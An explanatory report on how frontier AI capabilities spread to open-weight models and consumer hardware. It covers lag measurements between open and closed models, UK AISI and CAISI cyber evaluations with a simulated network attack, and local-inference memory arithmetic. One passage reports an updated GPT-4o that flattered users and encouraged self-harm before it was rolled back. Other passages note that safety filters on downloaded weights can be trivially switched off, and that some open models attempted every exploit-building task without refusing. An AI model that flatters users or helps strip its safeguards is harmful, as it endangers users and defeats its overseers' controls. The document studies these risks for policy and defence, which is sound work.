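# How frontier AI know-how and capabilities spread to consumer hardware and open research, and whether the spread can be reversed

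## What must spread for an AI capability to spread

AI proliferation is the spread of abilities from the few companies that first develop them to other organisations and individuals. Usually, an ability first appears in a model that only its developer can run, then other developers publish models that match it, and later a model small enough for a home computer matches it too. Governments and AI companies follow this closely because the same abilities have both good and harmful uses (a model that writes working software also helps people write malware), and because many plans for limiting the dangers assume that somebody can decide who can use these abilities.

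These models are neural networks, programs built from layers of connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous set of examples until the network's outputs are good. A large language model has billions of weights, which encode what the model can do on its own.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to it, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads), a full account of the model's design and enough code to run it. The *International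 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to releases of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. Much of what people call "open source" AI is only open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code.

### The parts of a capability

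*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, meaning computing work and the chips that do it. Skilled people combine these inputs, and training turns them into a model's weights. Before the model can do much in the world, somebody has to build more software around it. These six parts, counting the people, spread in very different ways.

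A model's weights are stored as a file that can be copied. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, which a gigabit home connection can download in about half an hour. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner still has the original. This also makes closed models worth stealing, although the *International AI Safety Report* listed no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

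Someone who has a model's weights can run it but doesn't thereby learn how to build one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), releasing only the weights, only the training code or only the dataset does not let anyone else reconstruct the model, or even check that the weights came from the training the developer described. Even a release with all 17 components of the Linux Foundation's openness standard does not guarantee that a rebuilt model will have identical weights. Identical weights matter little for the spread of a capability, since a different model that does the same job is enough.

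The training method exists partly as code and partly as skill. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that data-processing code lets another team reproduce the data pipeline, and that training code lets it rebuild the model's design from scratch and train it end to end. Both kinds of code are as easy to copy as weights. The skill, such as knowing which settings to try or what to do when a training run goes wrong, is harder to write down.

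Data, too, consists of files, and much of it starts as public web pages. The expensive part is collecting and cleaning it, removing duplicates, and paying people to write examples or grade answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the data-labelling market in 2023. Copying a finished dataset costs almost nothing, but few developers of leading models publish theirs.

Compute is the physical part of what must spread. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI through hardware because data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easy to share, whereas chips are objects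 that a government can count and withhold, and a handful of companies control key steps in making them.

People can't be copied either, though they change jobs and teach. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows how much their ideas matter. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors in 2017 used about as much data and compute as others already had. Once the inventors published the design, anyone could use it.

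A capability can also depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it search the web, run programs, remember earlier steps and pursue a goal over many steps. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Scaffolding can be copied like any other software, and it can account for much of a system's ability. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that some scientific results from AI came less from the raw power of the newest models than from how researchers had integrated them into a system. The filters that block dangerous requests are often part of the scaffolding too, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone who runs the weights themselves can trivially switch such filters off.

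### Training a model and running it

Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute than training it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average. To process one token, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights performs about 2N operations. Training also works backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight, which takes about 4N more operations per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, a formula that *Inference Compute-Optimal Video Vision Language Models* (2025) also uses.

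Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴, about 30 billion times fewer. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a top gaming card, would need about 1,900 years for the training and two seconds for the answer. These times assume that the model fits in the card's memory, which in practice is the tighter limit. Newer "reasoning" systems use more compute per question because they write long intermediate working before they answer, but even at 100,000 tokens an answer, training takes as much compute as 300 million answers.

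Training and inference also need differently built machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that training a large model can take tens of thousands of GPUs in parallel. Inference needs much less memory and computation because it has no backward pass. It also runs on fewer chips, so slower connections between them may be acceptable.

Inference can still take a lot of compute in total. A service that gives 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day would use as much compute on them in 300 days as it used on training, and with answers of 100,000 tokens it would do so in three days. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that inference compute overtakes training compute roughly when a model has generated more tokens for its users than it trained on, and adds that commercial frontier systems apparently tend to pass this point. Sastry and colleagues likewise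 judge that most AI compute now goes to inference, and Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its own workload.

Proliferation depends on who pays for training and who pays for inference. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats training as a fixed cost that yields weights any number of copies can use, and inference as a cost that recurs with each use. Once one developer has paid to train a model and published the weights, everyone else pays only for their own use, which for a person with one computer means serving a single user.

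### Three stages of spread

A capability typically passes through three stages, which differ in who holds the weights and whose machine does the work.

| Stage | Who holds the weights | Where the model runs | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer | Data centres under the developer's control | The developer can monitor use, refuse customers, and change or withdraw the model |
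| Open weights on rented servers | Anyone who downloads them | A cloud company's data centre | The cloud company can cut off a customer; the developer can only publish a newer version |
| One's own machine | The user | A PC or laptop | Nobody, short of reaching the machine itself |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show how a closed service differs from a downloadable model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once weights are downloaded, there is no central point from which to observe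 how people use, adapt or share them.

A capability usually moves down the table when a different model reaches the same level of ability, because developers of closed models rarely publish those models later. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of standard tests, though o1's weights never left OpenAI. Running the capability on a personal machine usually takes another, smaller model that has caught up. *Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag for the best open-weight models at about four months since January 2026, and the time for frontier performance to reach consumer graphics cards at a year or less.

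A model can catch up with another in one capability but not in others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, counts a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability. Its example is a model that can replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network on its own. The average lag across many tests can therefore be longer or shorter than the lag for the capability that worries people.

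### Access, making and adoption

"Spread" can mean that more people can use a capability (access), could build it (ability to make), or actually use it (adoption). These can grow at quite different speeds.

Access to a model grows when a developer opens a service, cuts a price or publishes weights, while the ability to make one grows when more organisations have the method, the data, the chips and the people. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) similarly separates access to a model from the components that let others replicate it. A student with DeepSeek's weights on a laptop has access but is no more able to train a rival model than before. Modifying a model falls between using one and making one. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that removing the safety features from a model with available weights takes far fewer resources and much less technical knowledge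 than training a new model. Publishing weights therefore lets people change a model as well as use it.

Adoption depends on more than access. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI models, reports that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. Use was still concentrated in a few regions and tasks. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that frontier models are now so widely available that differences in what companies get out of them must come from the companies' own ability to absorb new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the delay between a new capability and its economic effect to the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation.

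Slow adoption somewhat eases the fear of sudden mass unemployment, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, where a few determined users can be enough to cause harm. The Knight essay uses arguments other than slow adoption to make its case about misuse. Commey's model shows why access is the thing to track for misuse. It separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights, find a foreign substitute or train a model on another model's outputs, from opportunistic attackers, whose numbers rise as public access gets cheaper.

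### The argument that control can at most delay

A common argument about AI policy draws these points together. It has four premises.

1. The know-how for building capable models is widely held. Published research, developers' accounts of their training runs and the whereabouts of experienced researchers bear on this.
2. Capabilities that appear at the frontier reach ordinary machines quickly. The evidence is dated test scores, which show when open-weight and local models matched a closed one.
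3. No scarce physical input blocks AI as the difficulty of enriching uranium blocks the bomb. Here the evidence is a comparison of the two supply chains, and of how much each technology needs its scarcest input.
4. What has spread cannot be recalled. Attempts to withdraw released models bear on this, as do historical cases in which people lost a technology or gave it up.

The conclusion is that control can at most delay the spread of an AI capability.

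Versions of this reasoning are common. An article in the online journal *Just Security* argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once innovation has spread worldwide through open-weight releases and the communities that adapt them. It grants that controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable and asks for work on resilience to their risks. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that existing rules suit a "Big Compute" world of large closed models on trackable machines, and that small, open and decentralised models are undermining those rules. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a nonproliferation policy for AI in which states track chips, stop smuggling and keep the most dangerous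 weights from rogue actors. That plan makes sense only if premise 3 is false, at least for the models that matter most.

The case for premise 3 depends on whether it is about running models or making them. The arithmetic above supports it for running models, since one user's share of compute is tiny. It is far from obvious for making a frontier model, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of chips. Someone could accept the premise for running models and reject it for making them, and would then expect new capabilities to keep reaching ordinary machines only as long as somebody with enough chips keeps publishing weights.

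Premise 4 applies only to what has already spread, which excludes models that nobody has yet released or trained. Even if released models cannot be recalled, the conclusion that future models cannot be stopped follows only if the other three premises hold for future models as well as past ones.

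## How many months open models trail closed ones

Lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers need scores from both kinds of model on the same test and the release date of each model. Studies published between October 2025 and December 2026 found lags of two to ten months. The estimates differ mostly because the studies used different tests and converted scores into months in different ways.

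### Turning scores into months

Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most direct method picks score levels on a benchmark, say every five percentage points. For each level that both kinds of model have passed, the lag is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. Averaging these lags over many levels and benchmarks gives an overall figure.

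OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it passed several levels that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same levels when it came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also finds a 130-day lag for R1, using an index that combines many tests. But OpenAI announced the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, so the lag is 46 days for any level that only the full o1 had reached before R1.

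The 4.3-month lag could be assigned to either date. A forward-looking measure assigns it to September 2024, because open models took 4.3 months from then to catch up. A backward-looking measure assigns it to January 2025, when the best open model matched the best closed model of 4.3 months earlier. Let C(t) be the highest score any closed model has reached by date t, and O(t) the highest score any open model has reached by then.

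- The backward-looking lag at t is the time since C first reached O(t).
- The forward-looking lag at t is the time until O reaches C(t).
- The score gap at t is C(t) − O(t), in points rather than months.

Defenders care most about the forward-looking lag, which is how long today's best closed abilities will take to become freely available. Nobody can measure it until an open model has caught up, and averaging only the lags that have already ended gives too low an answer for recent dates. Suppose closed models passed ten new levels three months ago and open models have since matched two of them. The average lag for those two is under three months, however long the other eight take. Nearly every published figure is backward-looking for this reason.

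A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a new open leader came out every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would grow from two months to six between releases and average four. "Two months behind" and "four months behind" would both accurately describe this record.

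### Broad measures of ability

Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it reported that the average lag since January had been four months, or 8 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, call this gap slightly larger than the earlier one.

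A rise of one month is too small to read much into, and the scale itself shifted between the two editions. OpenAI's o3 scores about 144 in the first and 147 in the second, while GPT-5 scores 150 in both. In October, Epoch AI described a 7-point gap as roughly the distance from o3 to GPT-5. On the newer scale, that distance is less than three points.

A small change in a single model's score can also change its measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, just below the 150.00 that GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. With a tenth of a point more, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5 and been compared with a later closed model, at the latest Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. Its lag could then have been less than five months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157, so the data are consistent with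 either lag. Averaging over many models reduces this problem, but a headline about one new release relies on a single estimate.

Raschka's figures come from a different index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis built to keep one scale over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by 71 days at its release in July 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed them by 95 days in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. The best Chinese open model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one, and the lag for open models as a group mostly reflects the work of a few Chinese companies.

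A spring 2026 comparison used about 110 measurements from nine benchmarks with public questions and eight whose makers keep the questions private. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had widened since.

### The eight-month estimate and its critics

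The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, also found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report placed V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
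|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language; private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
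| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school maths contest) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school maths contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school maths contest) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On maths and science V4 was level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. On the first three tests it was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5. (CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.)

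To estimate the lag in months from this table, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam scoring. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI estimated the abilities that best fit all the right and wrong answers and published them on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, these scores predict a success rate of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. CAISI then looked up when a closed model had first reached V4's level.

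This method is open to several objections. It assumes that one model's advantage over another is the same on every task, but V4 beat Opus 4.6 at maths and lost badly at hacking. Nearly every strong model passes the easier tests, so the few hard ones largely determine the ranking. CAISI also weighted its five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test of the nine it reported for V4, counted as much as the three maths contests together. Finally, CAISI is an American agency comparing American with Chinese models, and outsiders can't check the private PortBench results.

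CAISI's defence is strongest against the charge that it chose tests to suit a conclusion. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, ran V4 on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave all models the same scaffolding and token budget. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. DeepSeek had little chance to train on two of the three tests on which V4 did worst. None of this answers the objection about weighting, and a different but equally reasonable weighting would probably have given a shorter lag.

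CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) puts the model's overall ability at about that of GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a lag of six months. Some of the apparent two-month gain may come from the change in tests, because the results table omits ARC-AGI-2 and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 on PortBench (42% against 44%, within the margin of error).

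### Why the results disagree

Results differ most between public and private tests. Public benchmark questions end up on web pages that developers later use as training data, and developers can also train models on closely similar tasks. Both raise a model's score more than they raise its general ability. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8.

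Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes about them, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to appear close behind. But he says it would be naive to attribute their success to this alone (Lambert, 2026, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*). Open models do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests and very badly on a few unusual ones, such as ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems. He notices the weakness when he uses open models, for instance when one loses track of a long task and has to start again.

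Contamination can also inflate closed models' scores. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, a nominally private maths benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores. Inflated scores make closed models appear to reach each level of ability earlier than they did, so the measured lag is too long.

The way testers run an open model also affects the measured lag. To keep their benchmark questions private, many testers use other companies that host the model instead of the developer's own service. Those hosts sometimes run it with faults that lower its scores, making the lag look longer. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running them itself, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Even so, its maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

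The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can affect its measured ability by more than the lag between open and closed models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured the length of hacking tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Since Lyptus found that this length doubles every 5.7 months, the gain from the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, nearly twice the 5.7-month lag the same study found for open models.

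The tests a study uses also depend on when it began. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to an era, so no fixed set can measure all models fairly. Lambert estimates that each era lasts 12 to 18 months. Developers first worked on chat, maths and simple code, then on complex multi-step programming. Closed developers are now moving into accounting, law and health care, where few good tests exist yet. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind on tests, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that companies pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the lag in useful work shrank between 2025 and 2026, even though several test-based measures show a growing lag.

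### Cyber abilities

Hacking has the most detailed lag measurements, because governments worry about it and it is easy to tell whether an attack worked. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

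The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. The first has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

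The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main one, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

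Open models therefore seem to trail by more on long autonomous tasks than on short ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. When an attack stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep track of a long plan. If it couldn't keep track of the plan, the same weakness would show up in any long piece of work, and short benchmarks would miss it.

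A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 followed within weeks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

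The assessment does not estimate K3's lag in months. K3 is 95 days behind on Raschka's index, which uses broad tests, but it had a large deficit on the hardest hacking tasks.

By autumn the leading open model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* scores it on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and finds it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different timeline. It comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stricter rules for open releases. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and the paper counts GLM-5.3 among the models that can now do similar work. Both accounts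 can be true, because the first open model that can do something is usually less reliable at it than the closed model that did it first. The lag is therefore shorter when measured to a first success than to equal performance.

### The same lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the closed models are. If frontier scores rise by a steady v points per month and open models stay L months behind, the score gap is about v × L points. If the frontier speeds up and L stays the same, the gap grows in proportion.

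If open models trail closed ones by L months and the length of task a model can complete doubles every D months, closed models can complete tasks roughly 2^(L/D) times as long as open models can. Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a lag of 5.7 months, closed models can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long at the slower pace and twice as long at the faster one. Even if the lag and the pace stay constant, the difference in hours grows. At the faster pace, a closed model that can complete three-hour tasks is 90 minutes ahead of an open one, and one doubling later it is three hours ahead.

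In visual reasoning, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in performance. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models were about seven months behind, which corresponds to about 36 percentage points if the rise was steady.

A new closed model can suddenly widen the capability gap without changing the lag in months. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, one day before DeepSeek published V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, V4 was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5. The lag was eight months with or without GPT-5.5, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached V4's level. AISI described GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023, and warned that the four-to-seven-month figure does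 not predict whether open models will match them in the same time.

For the same reason, a shrinking lag doesn't mean open models are closing in on the frontier. The lag AISI measured fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while closed models made some of their fastest gains. Open models may have matched the closed models of early 2026 sooner than expected and still been further behind those of mid-2026 than they had ever been behind the frontier before.

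### What a lag in months leaves out

All of these dates are for models that outsiders could test. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, so a study that counts from general availability measures a shorter lag than one that counts from the announcement. The true lag, counted from the day a developer first had the ability, is longer than the published one by an unknown amount.

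For some users the lag is shorter than the published figure. AISI and CAISI turned off closed models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep the filters on. GLM-5.2 attempted all ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's safeguards test without refusing, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it either. An attacker refused by closed services may already get more from an open model than from a stronger closed one.

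AISI estimated that one long run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A weaker model at a seventieth of the price can make many more attempts for the same money, which partly makes up for a lower success rate, except on tasks it never solves.

The length of the next lag can't be predicted from a measured one. In September 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated a lag of about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Later that autumn, the site's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* described a possible lag of up to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and closed developers were making it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. The nine-month figure is a forecast. On Raschka's index that November,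 Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. On the better-known Intelligence Index from the same testing company, which had recently changed its mix of tests, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

These studies put a fairly firm upper range on how long frontier capabilities take to reach open models. None of the average lags exceeds ten months, even on private tests and when the testers had reasons to find a large gap. It takes longer still before a comparable model fits on a home machine. The averages also cover only levels that open models eventually reached. By July 2026, closed models could reliably complete "The Last Ones" and Kimi K3 could not, and the measured lag will include that gap only once an open model can do the same.

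## What runs on a computer a person can buy

Anyone may download DeepSeek V4 Pro, but almost nobody can run it at home. DeepSeek says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights. The files take up 865 GB, according to a web summary called *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*. A laptop with 128 GB of memory, the most that Apple offers, could hold the model only if each weight took up less than two-thirds of a bit.

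Many of the open models whose lags were measured in the last section are also far too big for a home computer. A computer can run a smaller model only if it has enough memory, and the speed of that memory determines how fast the model generates text.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs well only if all its weights fit in fast memory, with some room to spare:

memory needed = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory

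A model with 27 billion weights, a common size because it suits gaming cards, takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. Real files are a little larger because compressed formats also store some scaling numbers. The file for Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about 15 GB.

Most of the memory a model needs beyond its weights goes to the KV cache, the intermediate results it keeps for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In an August 2025 study of gaming cards, Epoch AI assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, about 7.1 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for the supporting software. On those assumptions, a model with 27 billion weights needs 23.8 GB, which just fits on Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB and can hold about 40 billion weights.

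Longer texts lower these ceilings. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, according to Epoch AI, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB and leave the RTX 5090 room for only about 25 billion weights. Some newer models seem to need much less cache. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that the popular program llama.cpp accepted a text length of 262,000 tokens on that card. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, that length would require over 200 GB of cache. Either Qwen 3.8 stores far less per token or the program moved part of the load into the PC's slower memory. Slower memory would help explain why the first word of an answer took about 30 minutes to appear, though the testers concluded only that something in the software was broken.

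Ordinary PCs have much less memory. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b takes up 14 GB, almost all the memory of a 16 GB machine, according to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* Engadget recommends models with seven or eight billion weights for such a PC but warns that they are far less capable than frontier models.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

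Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, in fewer bits. A typical method divides the weights into groups of, say, 64 and stores the lowest value and a step size for each group. Four bits give 16 levels, so if the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4. Two bits give only four levels (−0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7), and the same weight becomes 0.2.

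Storing a model's weights at 4 bits each reduces its quality only slightly. Meta cut Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, from more than 55 GB to under 20 GB, and reports that accuracy fell by less than 1%, according to AI Central's *Agents Leave the Cloud*. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates a typical loss of one to three points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which the best closed models scored 57 in April 2026. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models already at about 4 bits, so home users run the same weights that testers score.

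### How fast a model writes

To produce a token, a computer has to read every weight that the model uses for it. On home machines the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token, so at 4 bits per weight, one with 70 billion weights reads about 40 GB per token. Apple's M4 Max chip has a bandwidth of 546 GB a second, which limits it to 13.7 tokens a second with this model. In practice it writes 8 to 12. Engadget estimates that five to ten tokens a second keeps pace with most readers. At ten tokens a second, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens takes 33 minutes to finish.

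Measurements on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, agree with the formula. It generated 38 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 4.42 with a 70-billion-weight one. The larger model has nearly nine times as many weights and ran nearly nine times slower.

With a mixture-of-experts model, the computer reads far fewer weights for each token. Most of the weights are in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller counterpart to V4 Pro, has 284 billion weights but uses only 13 billion per token. The computer must still keep all 284 billion readily available, because the next token may need any expert.

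The published version of V4 Flash is too big for a 128 GB laptop, although FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists its experts as already stored at 4 bits and most other weights at 8. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, made an 80.8 GB version that averages about 2.3 bits per weight. He compressed the experts to roughly 2 bits and left the weights that the model uses for every token at 8 bits, since errors there would affect every word. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the loss from this compression slightly above the usual one to three points but gives no measurement.

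V4 Flash uses only 13 billion of its weights for each token. These take up between 3.3 and 13 GB, depending on how many are stored at 2 bits and how many at 8. Apple's newer M5 Max can read 614 GB a second from memory, so its ceiling is somewhere between 47 and 190 tokens a second. If the model had to read all 80.8 GB for each token, the ceiling would be 7.6 tokens a second.

Models that use only some of their weights for each token fall further short of their speed ceiling than dense models do, because they spend less time reading weights and so other work takes up a larger share of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights per token, which gives a ceiling of about 200 tokens a second on the M4 Max, but it reaches only 40 to 60. On an older RTX 3090 card, InsiderLLM's *Qwen's Coding Model Looked Like the Worst* found that a model with 3.3 billion active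 weights wrote about five times as fast as a dense model with 27 billion, although the first model reads about an eighth as much per token.

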